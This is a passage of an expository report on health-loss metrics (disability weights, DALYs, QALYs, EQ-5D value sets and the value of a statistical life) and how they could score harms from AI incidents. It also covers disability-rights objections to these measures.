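Each answer is only ordinal, so Salomon and colleagues estimated the distances between states from the amount of disagreement between respondents. When two states are about equally bad, people split evenly, and when one is far worse, almost everyone gives the same answer. A probit model expresses this idea as a formula:

P(A judged healthier than B) = Φ(s_B − s_A)

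Here s_A and s_B are the severities of the two states, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An even split means the two states are equally severe. If 84% of people judge A healthier, B is one unit more severe, and if 98% do, B is about two units more severe.

In the model, more agreement about which of two people is healthier implies a larger difference in their health, which is not always true. Nearly everyone would judge a person with back pain and a missing toe less healthy than a person with only the same back pain, but the difference is slight. Such pairs were probably uncommon, because the surveys drew pairs at random from very different conditions.

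The probit scale has no fixed zero and doesn't include death, so the researchers needed a second kind of question to anchor it. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015) describes the version in the European survey. Respondents chose which of two health programmes had the greater overall benefit to the population's health. One prevented 1,000 people from getting an illness that kills quickly, and the other prevented between 1,500 and 10,000 people from getting a nonfatal illness that causes lifelong problems. If preventing 4,000 lifelong illnesses seems as good as preventing 1,000 deaths, the disability weight is 1,000/4,000, or 0.25. For the 2010 edition, Salomon and colleagues asked such questions about 30 states. They fitted a line relating the answers to the probit results, after a transformation that keeps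 the weights between 0 and 1, and used it to estimate weights for all the other states.

Comparisons between injuries and deaths depend most on this anchor, and the evidence for it is thin. In the European survey, people were only 12 to 19 percentage points more likely, depending on their education, to choose the illness-prevention programme when it prevented 10,000 illnesses instead of 1,500. Haagsma and colleagues had expected a larger shift and doubt that the question works in web surveys of the general public. The 2015 weights therefore still use the anchor from the earlier web survey, whose participants were volunteers, 93% of them with higher education. The household surveys never included the question, so Salomon and colleagues could not say whether people in different countries make similar trade-offs between death and illness.

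The evidence is better for how states of health compare with one another. In the 2012 study, every survey's results correlated with the pooled results at 0.9 or higher, except Bangladesh's, which correlated at 0.75. Individual answers were noisier. Respondents who saw the same pair twice gave the same answer 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. High correlations can also hide large differences for particular conditions. Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, surveyed 37,318 people and found that 24% of the weights differed from the GBD's by more than a factor of two.

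### Typical weights

These are some of the 2015 weights:

| State of health | Disability weight | 95% uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mild anaemia | 0.004 | 0.001–0.008 |
| Loss of one leg, treated | 0.039 | 0.023–0.059 |
| Blindness | 0.187 | 0.124–0.260 |
| Spinal cord injury below the neck, treated | 0.296 | 0.198–0.414 |
| Moderate depressive episode | 0.396 | 0.267–0.531 |
| Severe long-term effects of a stroke | 0.552 | 0.377–0.707 |
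| Severe long-term effects of a brain injury | 0.637 | 0.462–0.789 |
| Acute schizophrenia | 0.778 | 0.606–0.900 |

Most weights are low, with a median of 0.128. Some depend heavily on how the health state is described. In 2012, the weight for a treated spinal injury below the neck was 0.047, but the description didn't mention incontinence. The 2015 description did, and the weight rose to 0.296. The weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215 after the researchers added difficulties in communicating and relating to other people.

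Disability weights also depend on what people are asked. The weight for blindness fell from 0.60 in WHO's earlier figures to about 0.20 in 2012. Salomon and colleagues suggest that this was partly because they asked about health, while the older weights also reflected wellbeing. A blind person may be healthy and still find many things harder to do.

The formula also assumes that one weight applies however long a condition lasts. Salomon and colleagues tested part of this assumption in 2015 by having respondents compare two people with different conditions. They asked some respondents to imagine that both conditions would last a week and others that both would last a lifetime. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.98, which is good evidence that duration doesn't change how conditions compare with each other. But because both people in each pair had their condition for the same length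 of time, the study doesn't show that twenty years of paralysis are twenty times as bad as one year.

### Age weighting and discounting

Early DALYs had two further adjustments. Age weighting made a healthy year count for less in childhood and old age than in between. *Incorporating Scale Dependence in Disease Burden Estimates*, a study of sleeping sickness in Uganda, attributes this to people's different social roles at different ages. Discounting made future years count for less than present ones, because societies generally prefer benefits sooner. GBD researchers dropped both adjustments in the 2010 edition, and WHO also dropped them.

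*Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (GBD 2023 collaborators, 2025) describes GBD 2023, the latest release. It multiplies existing cases by disability weights and deaths by standard life expectancy, then adds the two. It reports a world total of 2.80 billion DALYs for 2023.

Some DALY studies correct for people who have several conditions at once, and an incident analyst needs to do the same. A treated spinal injury at the neck has a weight of 0.589 and a severe brain injury has a weight of 0.637. Adding them gives 1.226, which would make surviving with both worse than death (a weight of 1). Multiplying the fractions of health that remain and subtracting the product from 1 gives a combined weight of 1 − (1 − 0.589) × (1 − 0.637), or about 0.85.

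Economists still discount DALYs when they compare the costs and benefits of health programmes, and international guidelines commonly recommend 3% a year. WHO's 2021 guidance is to report results both with health discounted at 3% and with health undiscounted. One argument for discounting health at the same rate as money is that otherwise a programme can look more cost-effective the longer a government postpones it. That argument has little force for a tally of harm that involves no spending. A year of paralysis in 2060 is as bad for the person who lives through it as a year of paralysis now, so an undiscounted total is the better default for incidents.

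### A death compared with a lasting injury

Three incidents serve as examples, with illustrative figures for remaining life expectancy. The first kills a 40-year-old who had 48 years remaining. The second causes a permanent spinal injury to a 20-year-old who has 66 years remaining. The third kills an 80-year-old who had ten years remaining.

- Death at 40: 48 DALYs
- Spinal injury at 20: 0.296 × 66 = 19.5 DALYs
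- Death at 80: 10 DALYs

The injury counts for less than half as much as the death at 40 and nearly twice as much as the death at 80. A count of deaths would leave out the injury. The weight of 0.296 is the 2015 figure for a treated injury below the neck, and the calculation assumes the patient lives as long as anyone else. The next table varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Spinal injury | Death at 40 | Death at 80 |
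|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 19.5 | 48 | 10 |
| Weight at the bottom of its interval (0.198) | 13.1 | 48 | 10 |
| Weight at the top of its interval (0.414) | 27.3 | 48 | 10 |
| Weight from 2012 (0.047) | 3.1 | 48 | 10 |
| Below the neck, untreated (0.623) | 41.1 | 48 | 10 |
| At the neck, untreated (0.732) | 48.3 | 48 | 10 |
| Injury at 40 instead of 20 | 14.2 | 48 | 10 |
| Injury at 80 instead of 20 | 3.0 | 48 | 10 |
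| 3% annual discount rate | 8.5 | 25.4 | 8.6 |

The order of the three incidents stays the same across the uncertainty interval of the weight. The injury counts for more than the death at 80 as long as its weight is above 10/66, or about 0.15. The 2012 weight was well below that, so adding incontinence to the description changed the result more than the statistical uncertainty does. The uncertainty intervals don't include this kind of error, so an analyst should check what a description leaves out before relying on its weight.

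Age matters because it determines how long the injury lasts. With the 2015 weight, a spinal injury counts for more than the death at 80 only if the patient has more than about 34 years left to live.

Discounting also narrowly reverses the order of the injury and the death at 80. At a 3% rate, L years count as (1 − e^(−0.03L))/0.03 years. The injury's 66 years shrink to 28.7, while the ten years lost to the death at 80 shrink only to 8.6. Discounting most reduces the weight of lasting injuries to young people, because many of their years of disability are far in the future.

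### Years lost or equal value for every death

In DALYs, one death at 40 counts as much as almost five deaths at 80. Many people will object, and Turner and colleagues note the concern that life-year measures discriminate against older people. The alternative is to give every death the same value.

The best argument for counting years is that a safety measure can only postpone a death, so its benefit is the extra life that someone gets. If all deaths count equally, an alarm that gives a patient one more week gets as much credit as one that gives a patient sixty more years. Counting years also doesn't have to be unfair over a whole lifetime. Everyone who reaches 80 was once 20, so the rule favours the same person when young and disadvantages them when old. This defence wouldn't work for a rule that favoured one sex or nationality.

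The best argument for equal value is that people have a right not to be killed, which doesn't weaken with age. Killing an 80-year-old is no less a homicide than killing a 40-year-old. The DALY comes from health planning, where officials divide a limited budget among people who all need help. An AI incident may instead be a wrong that a company has done to someone who never agreed to the risk, such as a care home resident killed by a careless error in medication software.

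GBD researchers already put equality before predicted years in one respect, because their reference table gives 40-year-olds the same remaining life expectancy in every country. A supporter of equal value can ask why they don't treat people of different ages equally too. The reply is that everyone ages, while most people born in a country where lives are short never get to live in one where lives are long. That is a convincing reply about fairness over a lifetime, but it doesn't address the right not to be killed.

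Years of life lost are the better measure for a developer choosing between mitigations, because that choice affects how much life is saved. They are less suited to a regulator deciding whether a death needs investigating, because responsibility for a death doesn't depend on the victim's age.

The choice also affects how injuries compare with deaths. If every death counts as 1 and every treated spinal injury below the neck counts as 0.296, whatever the person's age, three such injuries to 20-year-olds add up to 0.89, less than one death at 80. In DALYs, the same injuries add up to 58.6, nearly six times the total for that death. Publishing the number of deaths in each age group next to the DALY total would let readers make both comparisons.

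### What an incident report must record

An analyst can't calculate DALYs without knowing the victim's age, the injury, how long it will last and the prognosis. The injury has to be described specifically, because "stroke" covers long-term effects with disability weights from 0.019 to 0.588. For a patient with 30 years remaining, that is a range of 0.6 to 17.6 DALYs. The report should also include whether the injury was treated, since the weight for a spinal injury below the neck is more than twice as high without treatment.

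The DALYs for a non-fatal injury are its disability weight multiplied by its duration in years, so a lasting injury counts for more than a passing one with the same weight. A broken forearm has a short-term weight of 0.028, so if it heals in six weeks it amounts to 0.028 × 42/365, or about 0.003 DALYs. That is a little over one day of healthy life lost.

The prognosis should cover both recovery and survival. *Global, regional, and national burden of spinal cord injury* (2023) describes these injuries as a major cause of early death as well as disability. If the injury shortened the 20-year-old's remaining 66 years by ten, the total would be 0.296 × 56 + 10, or 26.6 DALYs instead of 19.5. Doctors often can't predict this in the first days after an accident, so someone has to update the report later.

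Existing tools can help with the coding. The entry *Global Burden of Disease Study (GBD) Disability Weights* in the Global Health Data Exchange, a data catalogue, includes a file that matches disability weights to the injury types in a US surveillance system. In *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort*, Gabbe, Lyons and colleagues (2016) calculated weights for individual diagnosis codes from the health reports of 29,770 injured patients. With these weights, an analyst could work from a hospital's diagnosis code instead of interpreting a news story. A severity grade alone is not enough, because a single level of MIT FutureTech's physical-harm scale covers both a victim who recovers in a month and one who never walks again.

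## Quality-adjusted life years and the money values built on them

The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, also combines health with length of life, but it counts the health people have instead of the health they lose. One QALY is a year in full health. A year in poorer health counts for its health-state value, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Ten years at a value of 0.7 equal 7 QALYs.

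Health economists use QALYs to compare treatments with different effects. Suppose a cancer drug gives patients two more years of life at a value of 0.6, and a migraine drug raises patients from 0.7 to 0.8 for twelve years. Each drug adds 1.2 QALYs, so a buyer can choose between them on price. NICE, which advises the health service in England on what to fund, divides a treatment's extra cost by its extra QALYs (NICE, *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update*, 2026). If the migraine drug costs £24,000 more than existing care, it costs £20,000 per QALY.

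Incident analysts can use the same calculation to measure health losses. An injury that lowers someone's quality weight from 0.9 to 0.6 for ten years is a loss of 3 QALYs.

### Three ways to value a state of health

*Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK* (Schneider, 2024) lists the standard gamble, the time trade-off and the discrete choice experiment as the most common ways to obtain health-state values. In all three, the value of a health state, such as chronic pain that makes it hard to work, is inferred from people's choices.

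In a standard gamble, respondents imagine choosing between living with the pain and taking a treatment that will either cure it or kill them at once. The interviewer varies the odds until the respondent can't decide. Someone who can't decide when the chance of a cure is 85% values life with the pain at 0.85, because the gamble is worth 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.

In a time trade-off, which involves no risk, respondents choose between ten years with the pain and a shorter life in full health. Someone who finds seven healthy years just as good as ten years with the pain values life with the pain at 7/10, or 0.7.

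In a discrete choice experiment, respondents only pick the better of two options. 1,000 people might choose between ten years with the pain and seven years in full health. An even split suggests a value of about 0.7 for a year with the pain, and if 700 people choose the seven healthy years, the value is probably lower. Researchers ask about many such pairs and fit a statistical model to the answers, much as the GBD researchers did for disability weights. If the questions mention neither death nor length of life, researchers need a separate anchor to place the results on the scale from 0 (dead) to 1 (full health).

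The methods can give different values for the same state because each is affected by something besides health. Standard gambles tend to produce higher values because people who dislike risk may refuse a 15% chance of death to be rid of the pain, even if they would give up three years in ten for the same relief. Time trade-off values depend on how much people care about the distant years they would give up.

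### From five answers to one value

Researchers ask the public about standard descriptions of health because asking about every patient's condition would take too long. The most common source of these descriptions is the EQ-5D, a questionnaire on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In its current version, the EQ-5D-5L, patients choose one of five levels for each, from no problems to extreme problems or being unable to do the activity.

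The five answers form one of 3,125 possible five-digit profiles, from 11111 for full health to 55555 for the worst state. According to ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026), an announcement from a professional society for health economists, a value set lists a deduction for each level of each dimension, and the value of a patient's health state is 1 minus the patient's deductions.

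Suppose a person with a spinal injury can't walk, has slight problems with washing and dressing, has moderate problems with usual activities and moderate pain, and isn't anxious or depressed. The person's profile is 52331. In the value set for England from *Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin et al., 2017), the deductions for the five digits are 0.274, 0.050, 0.063, 0.084 and 0. Subtracting their total, 0.471, from 1 gives a value of 0.529.

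Value sets are specific to a country. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest UK set, which is based on interviews with a representative sample of 1,200 adults. The researchers asked time trade-off questions about 102 of the profiles and estimated values for the rest with a statistical model. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) notes that critics have questioned whether researchers have properly justified and tested this kind of extrapolation.

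### States worse than being dead

Some respondents would rather die at once than spend ten years in a very bad state. The ordinary time trade-off can't express this, because respondents can give up at most ten years. Rowen and colleagues therefore used a composite version, which adds ten healthy years at the start for such states. Respondents compare ten healthy years followed by ten years in the bad state with a shorter life in full health. If they judge six healthy years to be just as good, the ten bad years offset four healthy ones, and the value is (6 − 10)/10, or −0.4.

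The worst profile has a value of −0.567 in the new UK value set and −0.285 in Devlin and colleagues' set. Devlin and colleagues found that about 5% of states were worse than dead, compared with over a third in the older UK set from the 1990s. Differences in method explain part of such gaps. Cheng and colleagues point out that the 1990s interviewers used different procedures for states better and worse than dead, so the positive and negative values may not be comparable.

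When Cheng and colleagues applied the new UK value set to 7,169 responses from a 2017 health survey, 1.2% of adults in England scored below zero. The survey left out people in communal establishments such as care homes. A negative score reflects what members of the public thought about an imagined health state, not whether the person with that score wants to die.

With negative values, an injury can count for more than a death. If someone who would have had twenty healthy years spends them in a state valued at −0.2, the loss is 24 QALYs, whereas dying at the start would lose 20. A hospital system that let this patient die would get a better harm score than one that saved the patient's life. Disability weights stop at 1, so a DALY total can't produce this result for a person who lives as long as expected. An incident analyst who uses QALYs could set negative values to zero and list those cases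 separately. This avoids scoring a death as less harmful than survival, though it understates some very severe suffering.

### Multiplying quality by time

In 1980, Joseph Pliskin, Donald Shepard and Milton Weinstein worked out what must be true of people's preferences for health-state value times years to represent them. There are three conditions:

- Independence: people's attitudes to gambles over length of life don't depend on their health, and their attitudes to gambles over health don't depend on how long they will live.
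- Constant proportional trade-off: someone who would give up two years out of ten to be cured would also give up eight out of forty.
- Risk neutrality: someone with a given state of health finds twenty years for certain exactly as good as an even chance of ten or thirty.

Independence and constant proportional trade-off together give

utility = v × Tʳ

where v is the health-state value, T is the number of years, and r depends on the person's attitude to risk. Risk neutrality makes r equal to 1, which leaves v × T. If r were 0.5 instead, forty years would be worth only 1.4 times as much as twenty, because √40/√20 is about 1.4. When health changes over a lifetime, the QALY also requires that a year's value doesn't depend on the years before and after it.

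People often violate these conditions. In a 1981 study of throat cancer, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked healthy volunteers how much life they would give up to keep their natural voice. When the volunteers expected to live five years or less, hardly any would give up any time, although they would trade some of a longer life. ECHOUTCOME, a project funded by the European Commission, asked 1,361 people from academia in four countries to choose between options such as fifteen years with a limp and five years in a wheelchair. Its researchers concluded in 2013 that the answers didn't fit the QALY's assumptions and advised against using QALYs in health care decisions. Officials from NICE and other bodies replied that the study was limited, that economists already knew about the problems, and that the alternatives were worse.

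The evidence is strong enough to reject the QALY as a description of how individuals weigh quality of life against length of life. But a funder or safety team may still have a moral reason to count every year equally, and the same reason favours not discounting future harm. This is difficult in practice because time trade-off interviews usually cover ten years, while a spinal injury at age 20 can last more than sixty.

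### The QALY compared with the DALY

Although the two measures share a structure, subtracting a health-state value from 1 usually does not give the disability weight, for the reasons shown in the table.

| | QALY | DALY |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Health that people have or gain | Health that people lose |
| Meaning of 0 | As bad as being dead | Full health |
| Meaning of 1 | Full health | As bad as death |
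| States worse than dead | Negative values | No values above 1 |
| Whose judgements | Usually one country's public, on which life they would prefer | People in many countries, mainly on which of two people is healthier |
| Death of a person who was already ill | Loses less than a healthy person's death | Loses the same as a healthy person's death at that age |

The spinal injury to a 20-year-old with 66 years remaining came to 19.5 DALYs, with a disability weight of 0.296. The next table compares this with QALY losses for the patient above, assuming full health without the injury. It also uses the older UK value set for the EQ-5D-3L, a version of the EQ-5D with only three levels. That version has no answer that fits a wheelchair user, who has to choose between "some problems in walking about" and "confined to bed".

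| Measure | Loss per year | Loss over 66 years |
|---|---|---|
| DALY, 2015 weight | 0.296 | 19.5 |
| QALY, three levels, "some problems in walking about" | 0.413 | 27.3 |
| QALY, five levels, unable to walk | 0.471 | 31.1 |
| QALY, three levels, "confined to bed" | 0.927 | 61.2 |

A death at 40 with 48 healthy years remaining counts as 48 DALYs or 48 lost QALYs. The injury counts for less than this death in the first three rows and for more in the last. The two answers on the old form differ so much mainly because the value set deducts a further 0.269 from any profile with a problem at the worst level, as *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Alava and Wailoo, 2026) explains. The profile is an example, and a patient with more pain or depression would lose more. One badly worded answer can change the result more than the choice between the QALY and the DALY.

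The measures also differ when the victim was already ill, which is very common. Only 44.6% of adults in the English survey reported full health on all five questions. Cheng and Li's *Contemporary EQ-5D-5L reference values for adults in Scotland* (2026) reports 20.7% among volunteers from online panels. A QALY analyst should compare victims' health after an incident with the health they would otherwise have had. If the spinal patient already had moderate pain, the loss from the injury is 0.387 QALYs a year instead of 0.471.

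In QALYs, killing a sick person counts as a smaller harm than killing a healthy one. The average quality-of-life value for people aged 75 and over in England is 0.812, so the death of an 80-year-old with ten years remaining counts as a loss of about 8.1 QALYs if the person's health was average, and 5 if the value was 0.5. Disability-rights advocates object strongly to this feature of the QALY. In DALYs, the loss is 10 whatever the person's health. For an incident total, the DALY's rule is easier to defend, because a company shouldn't get a lower harm score for killing someone who was already ill.

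### A new value set and a higher price for a QALY

NICE adopted the new UK value set on 27 August 2026. Until then, it used the three-level set, whose data came from the early 1990s, and had analysts convert five-level answers to the old scale. It had declined to use Devlin and colleagues' set because independent reviewers raised concerns about its data and modelling.

The new values are mostly higher and closer together than the old ones. Suppose a patient's value was 0.4 without treatment and 0.7 with it, and that these become 0.6 and 0.8. A year of treatment now gains 0.2 QALYs instead of 0.3, while an extra year of life in the untreated state gains 0.6 instead of 0.4. The change therefore favors treatments that extend life over those that only improve its quality.

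Biz and colleagues recalculated 39 past NICE decisions to measure the effect. Among 17 decisions on cancer treatments, the QALYs gained rose by an average of 12.5%. Among 11 decisions on treatments that didn't extend life, for other conditions such as migraine and psoriasis, they fell by 37.5% and the cost per QALY rose by 61.4%. Lamb (2026), writing for the drug companies' trade association in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warns that patients could lose access to some medicines. The association has a financial interest, but its assessment of 71 appraisals found the same general pattern as Biz and colleagues did.

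Incident totals would shift in the same way. Switching from the old value set to the new one would usually make non-fatal injuries count for less and deaths of people in poor health count for more. Biz and colleagues report that the two sets rank some pairs of health states in opposite orders. An incident report should therefore name its value set and keep the original answers so others can recalculate the total.

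The new set also changes which injuries count most. Anxiety or depression and usual activities have more influence than in the old set, while mobility and self-care have less, according to *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* by OHE, a health economics research organisation. OHE also points out that the interviewers asked people about their own health. When researchers ask what the health service should do for others, many people prioritise better quality of life over longer life for patients near death. An AI developer deciding which harms to prevent is also choosing for others, so asking people about their own health may not be the right approach.

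NICE's standard price limit for a QALY also rose in 2026, from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000. NICE (2026) announced in April that the change had taken effect. The government made the decision, and regulations in force since 24 March let ministers set the limit (UK government, 2026). NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year as a result, on top of about 70.

NICE's standard cost-per-QALY limit is a spending rule and doesn't measure how bad an illness is. NICE accepts £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for treatments of some ultra-rare diseases. It also multiplies QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 when a condition takes away a large enough amount or share of patients' future health. So officials who use QALYs every day don't value them all equally, and an AI developer who adopted the standard limit would be relying on one health service's budget decision.

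### The value of a statistical life

US road-safety analysts start from a different figure, the value of a statistical life. It is the total that people would pay for small reductions in risk that together would be expected to prevent one death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, the value is $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives this figure for analyses with 2025 as the base year. The department updates the figure for changes in prices and real incomes, using a method it adopted in 2013. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million.

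For injuries, the US Department of Transportation uses the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which trauma specialists developed to grade bodily injuries from 1 to 6, mainly by their threat to life. The department values each grade at a fixed fraction of a death, based on estimates of the QALYs lost to such injuries. Its *TIGER BCA Resource Guide* for transport grant applicants lists the fractions. The other two columns are calculated from them.

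| AIS grade | Fraction of a statistical life | Value at $14.2 million | Injuries equal to one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Minor | 0.003 | $42,600 | 333 |
| 2 Moderate | 0.047 | $667,400 | 21 |
| 3 Serious | 0.105 | $1,491,000 | 9.5 |
| 4 Severe | 0.266 | $3,777,200 | 3.8 |
| 5 Critical | 0.593 | $8,420,600 | 1.7 |
| 6 Unsurvivable | 1.000 | $14,200,000 | 1 |

Under the fractions, one death equals 333 minor injuries, whereas adding up the grades would make it equal to only six. Moving from minor to moderate multiplies the weight by nearly 16, while moving from critical to unsurvivable less than doubles it.

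Each fraction is an average for its grade, so it doesn't show differences in lasting disability within that grade. The fractions also don't vary with age, so a severe injury or a death counts the same at 20 as at 80. Another US agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, proposed in 2023 to value a child's life at twice an adult's. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) quotes the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who saw "no sound rationale" for that approach.

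Dividing $14.2 million by the 48 years that a 40-year-old might have left gives about $296,000 a year, several times NICE's standard limit for a QALY. The figures differ because NICE has to stay within a health budget, while the road-safety figure reflects what people would pay to be safer, so an analyst can't take the value of a death from one system and the value of an injury from the other.

### Cars have injury grades and chatbots do not

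A driverless car injures people in the same ways as any other car, so the fractions apply directly. Suppose a software update prevents one death a year across a fleet but causes 25 more injuries. The update is worthwhile if the injuries are minor, because together they count as 0.075 of a death, but it does more harm than good if they are moderate, because they then count as 1.175 deaths. Readers can't tell which is the case from a safety report that gives only the number of "injury crashes". Police records often use a coarser scale, and the Department of Transportation tells grant applicants to convert those records to AIS grades.

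Chatbot harms have no comparable scale. If a chatbot contributes to a suicide, the harm counts as a death, and a wound from self-harm has a grade on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS). But the AIS doesn't cover months of depression or delusions, and no agency has valued them as a fraction of a statistical life.

The EQ-5D could fill part of this gap because it includes a question on anxiety and depression and doesn't require a diagnosis. Devlin and colleagues' value set deducts 0.285 for severe anxiety or depression. If a chatbot caused six months of either in an otherwise healthy person, the loss would be about 0.14 QALYs, and about 340 such cases would equal the loss of 48 healthy years. Because the EQ-5D covers only health today, researchers would have to question users repeatedly and compare them with similar people who didn't use the chatbot. They would also need another way to record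 delusions, which can do serious damage without making the person feel anxious or depressed.

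## Disability-rights objections and the replies to them

Disability-rights advocates have campaigned against the QALY for decades. They mainly oppose its use in health insurance, but an AI harm metric built on QALYs or disability weights has the same problems. They make four objections, some of which also apply to the DALY.

### A disability that counts twice

The philosopher John Harris gave the best-known objection its name, "double jeopardy". As Harris (1987), in *QALYfying the value of life*, sets it out, the argument has four steps:

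1. A person with a disability has a lower health-state value than a person in full health.
2. Extending the disabled person's life by a year therefore adds fewer QALYs.
3. Officials who maximise QALYs will save the healthier person whenever they can't save both.
4. The disabled person's first misfortune thus becomes the reason for a second and worse one, which is unjust.

*How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources Without Discriminating Against People with Disabilities* (John, Millum and Wasserman, 2016) describes two patients, Valentina and Deepak, who both need a liver transplant and would each live for twenty more years with one. Valentina is otherwise healthy. Deepak is paraplegic, with a health-state value of 0.55. The transplant would add 20 QALYs for Valentina and 11 for Deepak, so maximizing QALYs would give the only liver to Valentina.

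Harris accepts using QALYs to choose between treatments for the same patient, but he thinks it is a mistake to use them to choose between patients. Someone may prefer one healthy year to three years of severe discomfort without agreeing that a stranger with one healthy year ahead should live in their place.

Peter Singer, John McKie, Helga Kuhse and Jeff Richardson replied in 1995 with a thought experiment from John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing who they would turn out to be. Singer and his co-authors argued that self-interested people behind the veil would save whoever had the most to gain from surviving. Pomona College's *QALYs and the original position*, a set of philosophy course notes, gives the kind of calculation this argument relies on. Someone with an even chance of being Valentina or Deepak can expect 0.5 × 20, or 10 QALYs,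 if the liver always goes to patients like Valentina. If a coin toss decides, they can expect 0.25 × 20 + 0.25 × 11, or 7.75. Singer and his co-authors also pointed out that when the choice is between treatments that improve health, QALYs usually favour people in poor health, because such people have more room to improve.

Harris answered in *Double jeopardy and the veil of ignorance* (1995) that the value of a life doesn't vary with its quality or expected length. In his view, everyone who wants to go on living has an equal interest in doing so. John and colleagues find a different weakness. They imagine two people aged 40, one healthy and one with a value of 0.55, who would each live another 40 years if saved. If their health has been the same all their lives, the person behind the veil is choosing between these whole lives, measured in QALYs:

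| Rule | Life of the healthy person | Life of the disabled person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the healthy person | 80 | 22 | 51 |
| Save the disabled person | 40 | 44 | 42 |

Saving the healthy person gives the better average, but the worst possible life is then 22 QALYs instead of 40. Rawls thought people behind the veil of ignorance would protect themselves against the worst outcome. The thought experiment therefore supports QALYs only for people who already think averages are what matter.

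A stronger reply to Harris is that the alternatives have serious problems too. If officials count every year of life as 1, whatever the person's health, Valentina and Deepak have equal claims, but curing paraplegia adds no value because a year with it already counts as 1. Philosophers call this the QALY trap. A single scale can't value saving disabled and healthy lives equally and also value curing disabilities.

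Beckstead and Ord generalize the problem in *Bubbles under the wallpaper*. Two 20-year-olds, Alice and Beth, have a fatal disease, and there are resources to treat only one. Option X gives Alice 45 years of life with blindness, option Y gives Beth 60 years with blindness, and option Z gives Beth 35 years with full sight. After careful thought, Beth prefers Z to Y.

- Choosing X over Y gives someone a smaller benefit when a larger one was available.
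- Choosing Y over Z gives Beth a life she likes less and helps nobody.
- Choosing Z over X passes over Alice, who would gain more years, because she would be blind.

Anyone who avoids all three must prefer Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z. Those preferences are circular, so a person who paid a penny for each improvement would end up back at the start with less money. Beckstead and Ord conclude that favouring the sighted patient may be the least bad result. John and colleagues think this conclusion is premature, because there can be good reasons to give a smaller benefit to someone who is worse off, and because Beth's preference for Z doesn't give her a right to it.

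Harris's objection shows that using QALYs to allocate care disadvantages disabled people, but it does not prove that QALYs are the wrong tool.

### Weights from people who don't have the disability

Disability-rights advocates argue that the people living with a condition are the best judges of how bad it is, and that they report better lives than outsiders expect. In a 1999 study, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people and found that just over half of those with serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. They called this the disability paradox. *Disability, discrimination and death* cites similar evidence that children with cerebral palsy report general satisfaction close to that of other children.

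Most weights come from people who don't have the condition being weighted. The National Council on Disability's *Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with Disability* (2019), a report by an independent US federal agency, cites a study which found that 76% of the QALY research it examined used the general public's preferences. Samples of the public include some disabled people, but few with any particular condition. If people without a condition overestimate how bad it is, its weight will be too high.

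One reply is that people adapt to disability by changing their goals and comparing themselves with different people, so they may report a good life despite a real loss. People also adapt to poverty, and few would conclude that making someone poor is harmless. But this reply covers only part of the evidence, because some adaptation improves people's lives. A blind person's life gets better when they learn to navigate by sound and take up work that doesn't need sight, so they haven't just lowered their standards. John and colleagues accept that people are more adaptable than they expect to be, and that the usual values for most disabilities are far too low.

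Outsiders can also underestimate how bad a condition is. Steve Pearson, president of the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a US organisation that assesses whether drugs are worth their price, told the Council that healthy people may dismiss psoriasis as a rash, while patients find it painful and awful. Pearson favours informing the public about each condition before asking them to value it. The bioethicist David Wasserman told the Council that people would almost surely disregard the information.

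The other reply, made by the GBD researchers, distinguishes health from well-being. A person can have a good life without being in good health, so a blind person's report of a happy life doesn't contradict a disability weight above zero. This is a good defence of the DALY as a measure of population health, but a weaker defence of disability weights as severity weights, because severity means how bad a harm is for the person who suffers it. If the weights measure only health, an incident analyst needs further evidence that they also measure severity.

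Disabled people tend to rate their own lives higher than other people do, so using their answers instead would give more value to extending their lives and less to improving their health. Ari Ne'eman, a disability-policy researcher whom the Council interviewed, objects to a system that forces disabled people to choose between the two.

### Losses caused by social barriers

According to the social model of disability, much of what disabled people lose comes from how society is organized. A wheelchair user in a town with ramps and accessible buses can do far more than one in a town without them. A disability weight counts the whole loss as an effect of the person's body. Officials who rely on the weights will tend to pay for cures, even when removing physical and social barriers would help more.

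The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes goes further, arguing that a physical disability is a "mere difference", like sex or sexual orientation. She thinks it can make life harder, especially where people discriminate, without making it worse overall. John and colleagues find this plausible for deafness but much less so for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which gradually destroys a person's ability to move and leads to an early death. They add that some circumstances plainly make life worse, so even if Barnes is right about disability, officials would still have to weigh saving lives against improving them.

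Christopher Murray and colleagues defended the DALY by arguing that it measures health and that the same loss of health should count equally wherever it occurs. Otherwise a country could reduce its recorded burden of disease by building ramps, without any change in anyone's health. The economist and philosopher John Broome, quoted by John and colleagues, doubts that health can be separated from its surroundings, since deafness is less bad for someone with access to the internet. Officials who ignore the surroundings miss much of what makes a condition bad, but including them gives the same condition a worse value in a society that discriminates more, which seems to build the discrimination into the measure.

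The GBD's own weights suggest that health loss can't be cleanly separated from society's contribution to it. The weight for complete hearing loss rose sharply once its description included difficulties in communicating and relating to other people. Those difficulties depend partly on whether other people sign, write things down or provide captions, so the higher weight probably includes some of the social contribution that Murray and colleagues wanted to leave out.

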